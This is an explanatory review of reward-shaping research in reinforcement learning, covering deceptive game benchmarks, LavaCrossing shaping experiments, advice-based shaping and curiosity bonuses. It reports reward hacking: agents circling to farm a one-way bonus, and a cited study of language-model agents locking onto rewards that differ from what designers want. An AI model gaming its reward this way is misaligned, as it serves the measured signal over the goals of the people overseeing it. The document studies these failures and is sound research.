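Bontrager and colleagues compared this to the experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get a second. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) tests language models with the same choice, giving 1 point for eating the marshmallow and 2 for waiting until the end. Some planners did better than A2C at *Flower*, but Bontrager and colleagues thought those planners were probably just worse at collecting flowers, as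 the untrained agents were.

*Invest* produced the oddest behaviour. The player collects a few coins and can hand them to three bankers, who return a larger sum later:

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in game steps | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | −0.95 |

At the start of training, the agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They soon learned to avoid the bankers, because investing causes an immediate loss. They gave up Blue first, then Red and finally Green, and their scores fell.

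Later all five agents returned to the Green banker. After investing, each agent ran to a far corner, waited there until the money came back, and ran back to invest again. Some used the top corner and others the bottom one. They could have reinvested sooner by waiting next to the banker. But the run to the corner took about as long as the investment, so the reward arrived when they were there, and they seem to have learned that touching the corner helped to produce it. Bontrager and colleagues compared this to the pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed at regular intervals in 1948. The birds developed elaborate movements that had no effect on the food.

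The agents were wrong to ignore the Red banker, who offers a gain of 8 points in 60 steps, twice the Green banker's rate. It is less clear whether they were wrong to avoid the Blue banker. If they discounted at 0.99 per step, a common setting, investing with Blue would be a loss, as the last column of the table shows. Avoiding Blue would then be optimal for the discounted return, though not for the score.

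Even with this detour, the A2C agents averaged 69.6 points, more than every planner except Return42, which averaged 190. On *WaferThinMints*, A2C had the lowest average of all, −6.21, since dying costs 20 points. A waiter in this version keeps putting down mints at random and can trap the player, so a good player should stay hungry until near the end. The agents instead rushed to eat the first mints and then tried to avoid the rest. They were still improving when training stopped, so this result is less conclusive than the others.

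Bontrager and colleagues said that A2C and the planners were not directly comparable, because the planners had a simulator and the A2C agents had time to train. They also noted that newer learning algorithms might already solve the games. The A2C results cover only one algorithm with standard settings in 2019, and the table of 36 planners covers only the competition entries available by 2018.

### Later tests

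Anderson's thesis includes a later test of planners that combine several algorithms. Each algorithm assesses every move, and a separate component decides which assessment to follow. These ensembles had the three highest win rates on the deceptive games and were the only agents in that comparison to win *SisterSaviour*. Anderson also watched a person play the games. The player fell for some of the tricks too, but quickly learned to get around them and didn't repeat the mistake.

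Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini text descriptions of 118 GVGAI games, including the deceptive ones. The model had no simulator and no memory of earlier moves. It won about 10% of levels overall, but its win rate was 60% on *DeceptiCoins*, 50% on *SisterSaviour*, 100% on *DeceptiZelda* and *Flower*, and 0% on *Invest*. These win rates don't show whether the model avoided the traps, because both paths in *DeceptiCoins* and both doors in *DeceptiZelda* lead to a win. GPT-4o-mini was also far from the strongest model available when Li and colleagues revised their paper in 2026. They also tested newer models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, but only on six games outside the deceptive set.

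The *DeceptiCoins* failure has a close parallel in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before finding the better policy. Prompts to explore, a longer history of past moves, and a training term that encourages varied actions did not solve the problem. But in these worlds the reward the model receives differs from a hidden measure of what the designer wants, so the optimal policy may have changed as well.

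Much stronger models still have trouble with delayed rewards like those in *Invest*. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 leading language models manage the buying for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. Stock costs money now and earns it later, and in most of the tasks customers who receive too little gradually reduce their orders. The score is how much the value of the business has changed by the end. Only three models did better on average than a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, compared with $10,795 for a scripted version of expert practice.

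All nine models that were analyzed more closely bought less than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42% in weight. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. The business records omit sales lost to empty shelves, so unlike the planners in *DeceptiCoins*, a buyer could not find the best policy through computation alone. But missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In 50 cases that Bansal and colleagues examined, a model had noted that it should restock after a shortage, but it raised its orders in only 8. When they replayed these episodes with the noted orders, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

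## Lava crossing, where the optimum is kept and learning still suffers

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, but an agent may still take a long time to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls policy invariance "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, pointed out that theoretical work had mostly addressed only invariance, although designers use shaping to speed up learning.

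In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured the difference by training the same kind of agent on the same two tasks and changing only the shaping reward.

### Four rewards for the same room

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts at column 1, row 1 of a square room and must reach the goal at column 7, row 7. A straight line of cells divides the room, with a single opening that moves from one attempt, or episode, to the next. In SimpleCrossing the line is a wall, and in LavaCrossing it is lava, where stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal in n steps earns a reward of 1 − 0.9n/324, and an episode stops after 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 square of cells from its own position.

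Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate returns. They compared four main rewards:

- The sparse reward is the task reward alone.
- The straight-line potential is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is its value at the start, about 8.49.
- The shortest-path potential is −ℓ/L, where ℓ is the number of cells on the shortest route around walls and lava. Its value at the start, L, is always 12, because the agent can pass through the opening without a detour wherever it is.
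- The one-way bonus pays for every reduction in straight-line distance and charges nothing for an increase, so it is not potential-based.

Both potentials are 0 at the goal and in lava, as Grześ's rule requires. The agent never sees the full map, which serves only to compute the shaping reward during training.

With two further variants, the experiment had 160 training runs of three million steps each, 10 for every combination of task, view and reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered the conditions, measurements and statistical tests before each experiment. Their main measure was AUC, the area under the curve of success rate against training time. An agent that succeeded every time from the start of training would score 1.

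| Mean AUC | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Simple, 7×7 view | Simple, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| One-way bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat both the sparse reward and the straight-line potential by 0.27 to 0.39. The smallest difference, against the sparse reward with the larger view, was barely significant (p = 0.0499), but the result was clearer with the smaller view. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over the sparse reward, though with only 10 runs per condition, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the AUC by 0.12 (p = 0.002).

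The shortest-path potential helped because it led agents to the opening. Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined five runs with the sparse reward and found that most failures after about 100,000 steps were timeouts. In 88% of those cases, the agent had never crossed the line of lava. With the larger view, 23% of final test episodes under the straight-line potential ended this way, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential. On SimpleCrossing, agents with the sparse reward usually found the opening anyway, so shaping helped little.

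They also expected shaping to help more when the agent could see less, but they found no detectable effect of this kind.

None of the 20 runs with the one-way bonus learned either task. As with the bicycle, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by going round in a loop. Moving one cell towards the goal earns up to 1/D, or 0.118, and the agent can then turn round, step back and turn round again without penalty. The loop takes six actions, so with γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. Finishing from three cells away in the same row as the goal is worth only about 1.3, including the bonuses on the way. The bonus has therefore changed the optimal policy, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode.

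### Why stepping into lava can look attractive

Because the potential is 0 in lava, stepping into lava from state s earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s). Both potentials are negative before the goal, so this reward is positive. Halfway to the goal in a straight line, it is 0.5. The best possible step forward reduces d by 1 and earns

(d − γ(d − 1))/D,

which is about 0.12 at the same distance.

The advantage disappears over a whole episode because the potentials cancel, so shaping adds a discounted total of −Φ(s₀) = 1 whether the agent dies in lava or reaches the goal. An agent that steps into lava receives all the remaining shaping reward at once, while one that continues to the goal receives it gradually and then also receives the task reward. Stepping into lava is therefore never optimal, but an agent that has not yet reached the goal has no experience of the later shaping rewards on that route.

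Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training, and it did. This table gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |

The rule for terminal states can't explain why the straight-line potential caused more deaths than the shortest-path potential, since it applies to both. Suppose the lava fills column 4 except for an opening in row 2. An agent that follows the straight-line potential moves right and down until it reaches column 3, row 7. The goal is now 4 cells away in a straight line, but the lava is in between, and the only way out is back up to row 2. These are the shaping rewards in that corner:

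| Action | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|
| Step into lava | 0.471 | 1.167 |
| Step up, towards the opening | −0.010 | 0.094 |
| Turn on the spot | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The shortest-path potential gives a larger reward than the straight-line potential for stepping into lava here, because the corner is 14 steps from the goal by the real route. But it also rewards every step towards the opening, so the agent has a reason to leave the corner and little reason to enter it. The straight-line potential penalizes the step up and slightly rewards staying put. It probably caused more deaths by keeping agents next to the lava, where a random step can kill them, though Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not report how long agents spent there.

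They also tried to keep agents away from lava by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to it. This did not detectably change the AUC, and early deaths were slightly more frequent, at 56.3%. The penalty has two problems. Stepping into lava removes it, which raises the reward for that step by the same 0.118. The opening is also next to lava, so the penalty applies to the only safe route.

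Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) had already shown that such a corner can trap a learner. In *Keeping Your Distance*, they trained PPO agents in a maze with a reward based on the straight-line distance to the goal, mostly given at the end of each episode. This reward is not potential-based, but reaching the goal still yields the most reward. The agents learned to go to the end of one corridor and did not reach the goal in any of five runs.

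Trott and colleagues fixed this by running the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each attempt was rewarded for ending far from where the other ended, which made stopping in the same dead end every time less attractive. They also left the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of training, unless it reached the goal or the two ended near each other. With this method, the agent found the goal in all five runs.

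### An admissible estimate that still misled the learner

The straight-line distance never exceeds the length of the real route, so it is an admissible search heuristic. A* would find the shortest route through the opening with this heuristic, because A* can return to open nodes that it passed over earlier. PPO keeps no list of such nodes. It adjusts its policy towards whatever has recently earned more than expected, so it is more like greedy best-first search, which also does not benefit from admissibility.

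The shortest-path distance is also admissible, and it is much more accurate, though it still ignores turning actions. Both estimates would be safe in A*, but only the more accurate one helped the agent cross the lava.

However, an admissible distance does not always produce an optimistic potential. It does when the reward is −1 per step and γ = 1, but this task gives a positive reward at the goal and nothing before it, so V* is above 0 wherever the agent can reach the goal. Both potentials are below 0, which makes them pessimistic everywhere. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learner in the corner would in effect start with an estimate of −0.47 for every action under the straight-line potential. The true value of stepping into lava is 0, so the learner would raise its estimate for that action after trying it. PPO doesn't keep a table of estimates, so the equivalence is only a guide to its behaviour.

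A learner can also use an optimistic estimate to control exploration instead of adding it to the reward. Gupta and colleagues start from an estimate that exceeds V* everywhere when multiplied by some number β. Their algorithm caps learned values at this inflated estimate and gives smaller exploration bonuses where the estimate is low. They prove that its regret, the total reward it loses while learning, depends mainly on the states that the estimate cannot rule out.

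### Rewards for standing still

Pessimistic potentials have another side effect, which becomes visible when the shaping reward is split into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets rewards progress. The agent receives the other part, the per-step term, even if it stays in the same cell. With γ = 0.99 and the shortest-path potential, this term equals 0.01 × ℓ/12, so an agent that turns on the spot receives 0.01 per action in the starting cell and more in cells further from the goal.

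With discounting, finishing is still clearly better. Turning at the start for all 324 steps earns about 0.96, while reaching the goal in 20 steps earns about 1.78, with 1 from shaping and about 0.78 from the task. Without discounting, turning is better, earning 3.24 compared with about 2.0 for finishing. PPO optimizes the discounted total, but its updates rely on imperfect estimates over short stretches of experience.

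On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. In those runs, episodes that timed out had a higher undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The per-step term was an obvious possible cause.

To test whether the per-step term explains the loops, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the goal. The shifted potential is 1 − ℓ/12, so an agent that is closer to the goal than the start is now receives a small penalty for standing still. But 2 of 10 new runs also never learned, while every run with the sparse reward learned. The mean AUC was 0.61, not detectably different from the 0.65 without the shift. They concluded that the per-step term alone does not explain the loops.

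They suggested two other causes but did not test them. The critic has to estimate the return minus the potential, and the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole room, which is hard to infer from a small view. The training software also rescales rewards, which may have distorted the shaping.

The shift also gives the last step into the goal a shaping reward of −11/12. The task reward for that step is 1 − 0.9n/324, where n is the number of steps taken, so the sum is negative whenever the agent takes more than 30 steps. Reaching the goal still gives the higher discounted total, but a beginner's first successes usually end with a penalty. After 500,000 steps, 5 of the 10 shifted runs still succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with 3 of the 10 unshifted runs. Because the shift removed one possible cause of failure and added another, the experiment is a weak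 test of the per-step term.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried the shift only on SimpleCrossing, which has no lava. On LavaCrossing, the shift would have replaced the reward for stepping into lava with a penalty at every cell less than 12 steps from the goal.

### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding a constant to the potential does not change which states look better than others, and it cannot change the optimal policy as long as the potential stays at zero in terminal states. Likewise, in Cheng and colleagues' analysis of HuRL, adding a constant to every estimate changes neither the regret nor the bias. But Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the constant can determine whether an agent learns the task in a reasonable time.

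Their argument concerns the first few updates of a Q-learner. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀. After the agent tries an action, its estimate moves towards r + F + γQ₀, where r is the task reward. The estimate rises, and the agent tends to repeat the action, if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

The designer wants this to be true for steps that raise the potential and false for all others. However, if the task gives a reward of −1 per step and Q₀ = 0, the agent treats a step as good only when F is above 1. A typical potential with values between 0 and 1 never produces such an F, so every action looks bad at first and the agent ignores the guidance.

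To fix this, a designer can add k = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to every reward, which reduces the condition to F > 0. Lowering the potential by k/(1 − γ) in every non-terminal state adds k to the reward for each step between such states.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the distance to the goal. They combined starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 with two task rewards, either 1 at the goal or −1 per step. In every combination, only the matching value of k led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

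Even with a perfect potential, agents needed suitable starting estimates to learn quickly. On a 25×25 grid with V* as the potential, agents that started with estimates of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps, while one that started at 0 converged quickly. As in the corridor, low starting estimates can keep the agent repeating a poor first choice, while high ones make it try every alternative first.

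As in SimpleCrossing, the shift causes a problem at the end of an episode. With a penalty of 1 per step, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, k is 1 and the shift lowers every potential by 20. This adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, including at the time limit, where Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero. Some of their agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out, through the same mechanism that rewarded stepping into lava. With the matching k, runs on this version of the task therefore either converged very quickly or did not converge at all.

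They then tried two standard control tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to build up speed to reach a hilltop, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it does. The potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably only with k = 0 or k = 1, and k = 1, the theoretically recommended value, worked best.

In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Shaping made learning faster with k at or below 0, but the agent scored close to zero with every positive k tested. With γ = 0.99, a k of 1 would lower every potential by 100, so dropping the pole would immediately add 100 to the reward, while keeping it up would add the same amount gradually, at 1 per step.

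These conditions do not guarantee success with other learners. On SimpleCrossing, the shifted potential met them for ordinary steps, assuming starting estimates of 0, but 2 of the 10 PPO runs still failed.

### Potentials taken from the agent's own estimates

The agent could supply the potential so that designers don't have to choose it by hand. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the potential to η times the agent's current estimate of the state's value, where η is a number the designer chooses. The potential changes as the agent learns, so the theorem for fixed potentials does not apply directly.

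Adamczyk and colleagues proved that a learner with a table of estimates still converges if η is not too large. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most |η| + γ(1 + η), which has to be below 1. For a positive η, this means

η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

In the end, the estimate for each action is its optimal value minus a fixed fraction of V*(s), so the best action stays the best.

They then added the method to DQN on 40 Atari games. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled it in 5. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. The results for individual games may be somewhat inflated, because they chose the best of six non-zero values of η for each game using the same five runs that produced the scores. Even with η chosen this way, shaping made the score worse in 6 games.

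The proof does not cover the settings that worked. With γ = 0.99, the limit on η is about 0.005, but the best value over all the games was about 2, roughly 400 times that limit. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes it as unresolved how the speed at which a shaping reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better guidance. For a simple method of learning state values, Adamczyk and colleagues proved that this shaping is equivalent to dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η, so η = 2 would triple the learning rate. They acknowledge that DQN's updates are more complicated, but all their Atari agents had the same nominal learning rate, so some of the gain may have come from larger updates.

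## Arbitrary advice and curiosity bonuses

Many useful hints are not fixed potentials. A trainer may recognise a good move without being able to score every state, and a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen. Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved to bonuses like these. One published extension was wrong, and some of the correct ones are hard to use.

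### Potentials that change during learning

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change while the agent learns. Let Φₜ be the potential when the agent arrives in state s, and Φₜ₊₁ the potential one step later, when it arrives in s′. The shaping reward is then

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. Suppose cell 1 of the corridor has a potential of 2 when the agent enters, and the designer raises the potential to 5 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 2γ on entering and loses 2 on leaving, and these cancel after discounting, as they do with a fixed potential. If it lost 5 on leaving instead, it would have a net loss of 3 because it was in cell 1 when the potential changed.

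Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that Devlin and Kudenko also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence, which holds for fixed potentials, does not hold for changing ones. A designer therefore cannot replace a changing potential with a choice of starting values.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice is often about actions, such as "turn right here". In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore gave a potential Φ(s,a) to each pair of a state and an action. The shaping reward becomes

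F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The middle terms still cancel, but the total is now −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the first action. In any state, shaping changes the value of an action from Q*(s,a) to Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

This reverses the advice unless the agent corrects for it. In cell 2 of the corridor with γ = 0.9, going right is worth 10 and going left is worth 8.1. Suppose the designer recommends going right by giving that action a potential of 5 and every other action 0. The shaped values are 5 for right and 8.1 for left, so an agent comparing them goes left. The agent receives the reward for choosing the recommended action one step early, as part of the previous move, and loses 5 when it takes the action.

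Adding the potential back when choosing an action fixes this. The agent then compares 5 + 5 with 8.1 + 0 and goes right.

### An algorithm that accepts any advice

A trainer still has to express the advice as a potential, which can be difficult. Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé tried to automate this step in 2015. Their algorithm, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), takes any bounded advice reward X(s,a) and learns a potential that reproduces it. The potential has to satisfy γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = X(s,a), or

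Φ(s,a) = −X(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′).

This is the equation for the value of an action when the reward is −X. The agent can therefore learn Φ the way it learns its ordinary value estimates, by moving Φ(s,a) a little towards the right-hand side after every step. It keeps two tables, one for Φ and one for the value of the task reward plus F.

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back and the optimal policy stays the same. There was reason to doubt this, because once the agent has learned Φ, the shaping reward equals the advice on average, so the agent is maximizing the task reward plus the advice. If the advice were the bicycle's one-way bonus, the agent would have the same reason to ride in circles as before.

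Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the 2015 proof. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s,a), where Φₜ is the current potential. The proof instead used the initial potential Φ₀, which is correct only for the first action the agent ever takes. As Φ moves away from zero, the agent's estimates become biased by the current value of Φ.

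Their counterexample is a grid of two by two cells. Reaching the goal earns 1, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.3. A bad adviser adds 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can finish for a return of 1. If it steps away and back forever, and the step back earns nothing, the advice is worth

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10.

The advice has changed the optimal policy, even with such heavy discounting.

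Behboudian and colleagues ran each learner 50 times on this grid. An agent without advice learned the shortest route, but the DPBA agent did not. Raising the DPBA agent's initial rate of random moves from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference, as one would expect if DPBA had changed the optimal policy. When the agent added the current potential back before choosing an action, it found the shortest route.

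The original experiments used only good advice, which hid the problem. In one of them, an agent crossed a 20-by-20 grid to the bottom right corner, and the advice gave 1 for every move right or down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated this experiment and confirmed that DPBA sped up learning.

Even this advice could change the optimal policy. If the edges act as walls, an agent can push against the right-hand edge forever and collect 1 per step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ). Finishing from the cell above the goal earns only 2, including the advice, so pushing is better whenever γ is above 0.5. The agents reached the goal anyway, perhaps because Φ starts at zero and needs many pushes to reach the value at which each push earns the full 1.

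### Why the corrected version stops helping

Adding back the current potential makes DPBA safe, but it also removes the benefit. On the two-by-two grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even with a good adviser who rewarded moves towards the goal.

The first few updates show why. Suppose all estimates are zero and the agent takes an action that earns 1 from the adviser and nothing from the task. The shaping reward is zero because the potentials were still zero, so the ordinary estimate stays at zero. With the learning rate of 0.1 that worked best for Φ, the action's potential drops to −0.1. The agent adds this potential back to the ordinary estimate to score the action, so the action now scores −0.1, below the zero of every untried action, even though the advice was good.

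A second try gives a shaping reward of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the ordinary estimate rises to 0.02, but the potential falls to −0.19, so the score is −0.17. The estimate always lags behind the potential it is supposed to cancel. If both tables were exact, their sum would be the action's value in the original task, so any effect of the advice comes from this lag. When the advice is positive, the lag lowers the scores of the recommended actions.

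### Advice that guides actions and then fades

Behboudian and colleagues replaced DPBA with policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary estimates Q from the task reward only. It learns Φ from the advice as before, so −Φ(s,a) estimates how much advice reward will follow from an action. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

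The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. In the example above, the recommended action would score +0.1 after the first try, so the agent would repeat it. After C episodes the advice has no influence, and an agent that would have learned the task without advice can still learn it.

Like the heuristic in A*, the advice guides the search but stays out of the totals, which here are the estimates of task reward.

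On the small grid, PIES found the shortest route despite the bad adviser, and good advice made it slightly faster than an agent without advice. The benefit was clearer on the larger grid and in Cart Pole, where the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole leaned.

However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading speed to suit the advice. The best C on the small grid was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A trainer who does not know how good the advice is cannot match the speed to it, and a poor choice wastes good advice or prolongs the effect of bad advice.

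### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers also call it intrinsic motivation, because the reward comes from the agent's own experience. The simplest version counts visits and gives a smaller bonus each time the agent returns to a state. Random Network Distillation (RND) extends the idea to tasks with too many states to count. It trains one neural network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be large in unfamiliar states.

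A curiosity bonus can keep an agent exploring when it should finish the task. Forbes and colleagues cite the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks unpredictable experiences keeps watching a screen of random images. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, an agent trained with random network distillation (RND) tends to seek out danger in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. This behavior is known as "dancing with skulls".

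A fixed potential cannot represent these bonuses, because they depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. Bahrpeyma describes a solution for one class of them, which Lidayan and colleagues published in 2025. It uses a potential that depends on everything the agent has experienced, is bounded, and never decreases during training. One example is the number of different cells the agent has ever visited. The agent earns a reward once for each new cell, and a finite world eventually runs out of new cells. Lidayan and colleagues proved that the agent's policy then eventually becomes arbitrarily close to optimal. Bonuses from a noisy screen, or from a visit count that resets every episode, do not run out.

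### Paying the bonus back at the end

Forbes and colleagues proposed a method for a wider range of bonuses, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its curiosity bonus as usual until the last step of the episode. On that step it pays back everything it has received, scaled up so that the discounted total is zero. If an agent receives 1 on each of three steps and the episode ends on the fourth, then with γ = 0.9 the repayment is

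1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9 ≈ 3.72.

Discounted to the start of the episode, this is worth 2.71, the same as the three bonuses.

Any bonus can be written as a difference of potentials, though the final potential needs special treatment. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from time t onward. Then the bonus at time t is Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which has the potential-based form with Φ = −U. The designer does not need to know U, because the agent only receives the bonus.

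Deducting the bonuses later preserves the optimal policy because the agent gains nothing by collecting more of them. Halfway through an episode, the agent can no longer change the deduction for bonuses it has already received, and any further bonus adds an equal deduction. This argument fails if a bonus depends on what the agent does later, so Forbes and colleagues exclude such bonuses, including empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have a large effect.

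The repayment can still mislead the search. Curiosity bonuses are positive, so repaying them puts a large penalty on the last step of every episode, and an agent may learn to avoid whatever happens at the end, including reaching the goal. Forbes and colleagues tested a normalised version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that bonuses and repayments average about zero.

### DoorKey and Cliff Walking

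In DoorKey, one of the MiniGrid tasks, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps to earn a reward of 1. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a cell during the episode, counted separately with and without the key. Forbes and colleagues used three combinations of α and γ.

With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by delaying one step, but it earns 0.025 for its first visit to a cell and 0.005 for its fifth. It should therefore wander until it has visited each nearby cell about five times. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 by delaying one step and earns only 0.005 for a first visit, so it should go straight to the goal.

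The table gives the number of training steps, in millions, before each agent learned the task, followed by its average episode length afterwards.

| | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 steps | never | never |
| Bonus alone | 1.46; 37.3 steps | 2.88; 60.5 steps | 6.07; 62.0 steps |
| PBIM | 2.29; 37.1 steps | never | never |
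| Normalised PBIM | 1.67; 36.4 steps | 1.67; 51.8 steps | 1.26; 51.2 steps |

Normalised PBIM had the largest advantage where the bonus changed the optimal policy most. In the first column, it learned more slowly than the agent with the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent using normalised PBIM learned too early that the bonus was worthless and stopped exploring. PBIM without normalisation also preserves the optimal policy, but it never learned the task in the two harder settings.

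These averages come from the last 1,000 data points of a run, so they do not measure how much the outcome would vary between training runs. Normalised PBIM took about 51 steps in the harder settings and 36 in the easiest, although the task was the same. Its policy was therefore probably still some way from optimal, as Forbes and colleagues acknowledge.

Cliff Walking was a test of safety in which a Q-learning agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal. The world was so small that the agent needed no help exploring. Over 10 runs, neither agents with an RND bonus nor agents with plain PBIM learned to reach the goal. Agents with normalised PBIM earned as much task reward as agents with no bonus and found the same shortest path along the edge.

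Forbes and colleagues then lengthened the grid to 50 columns, which made exploration difficult. Agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly higher returns than agents with no bonus, but agents with RND did not. No agent learned a stable policy, and average returns stayed below −100, which indicates that the agents usually fell off the cliff.

### Why repayment failed in a long game

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with RND as the bonus. PBIM never scored a point, with or without normalisation, though each version had only one run. The cause was the size of the penalty that cancels the bonuses at the end of the episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 on the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000 on the last.

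Generalized Reward Matching, a later method from the same research group, can instead subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. A delay of one step worked best, but agents still scored significantly lower than those trained with RND alone. A short delay avoids the huge penalty but leaves little of the bonus, and having no delay would cancel each bonus immediately.

PIES had the opposite problem. It steadily reduced the weight of the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They still needed the bonus to find rewards, but PIES preserves the optimal policy only by removing it.

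### Correcting only the misleading bonuses

The method that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* introduces, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would make a worse action look acceptable or a good one look bad. It needs separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus. For the agent's current policy, let V_E and Q_E be the values of a state and of an action in task reward, and let V_I be the value of a state in bonuses. If the agent takes action a in state s and receives the bonus F, the difference between the total value of the state and the total value of the action is

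Ω = [V_E(s) + V_I(s)] − [Q_E(s,a) + F + γV_I(s′)].

ADOPS adds a correction to the bonus:

- If Q_E is below V_E, the correction is min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a very small positive number. It lowers the bonus if the action would otherwise look as good as the policy's average.
- If Q_E is at least V_E, the correction is max(0, Ω). It raises the bonus if the action would otherwise look worse than average.

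Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability. The average task value is 10 and the average bonus value is 4, so the average total is 14.

| Action | Task value | Bonus value | Sum | Correction | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 16 | −2 − ε | 14 − ε |
| C | 12 | 0 | 12 | +2 | 14 |
| D | 11 | 6 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

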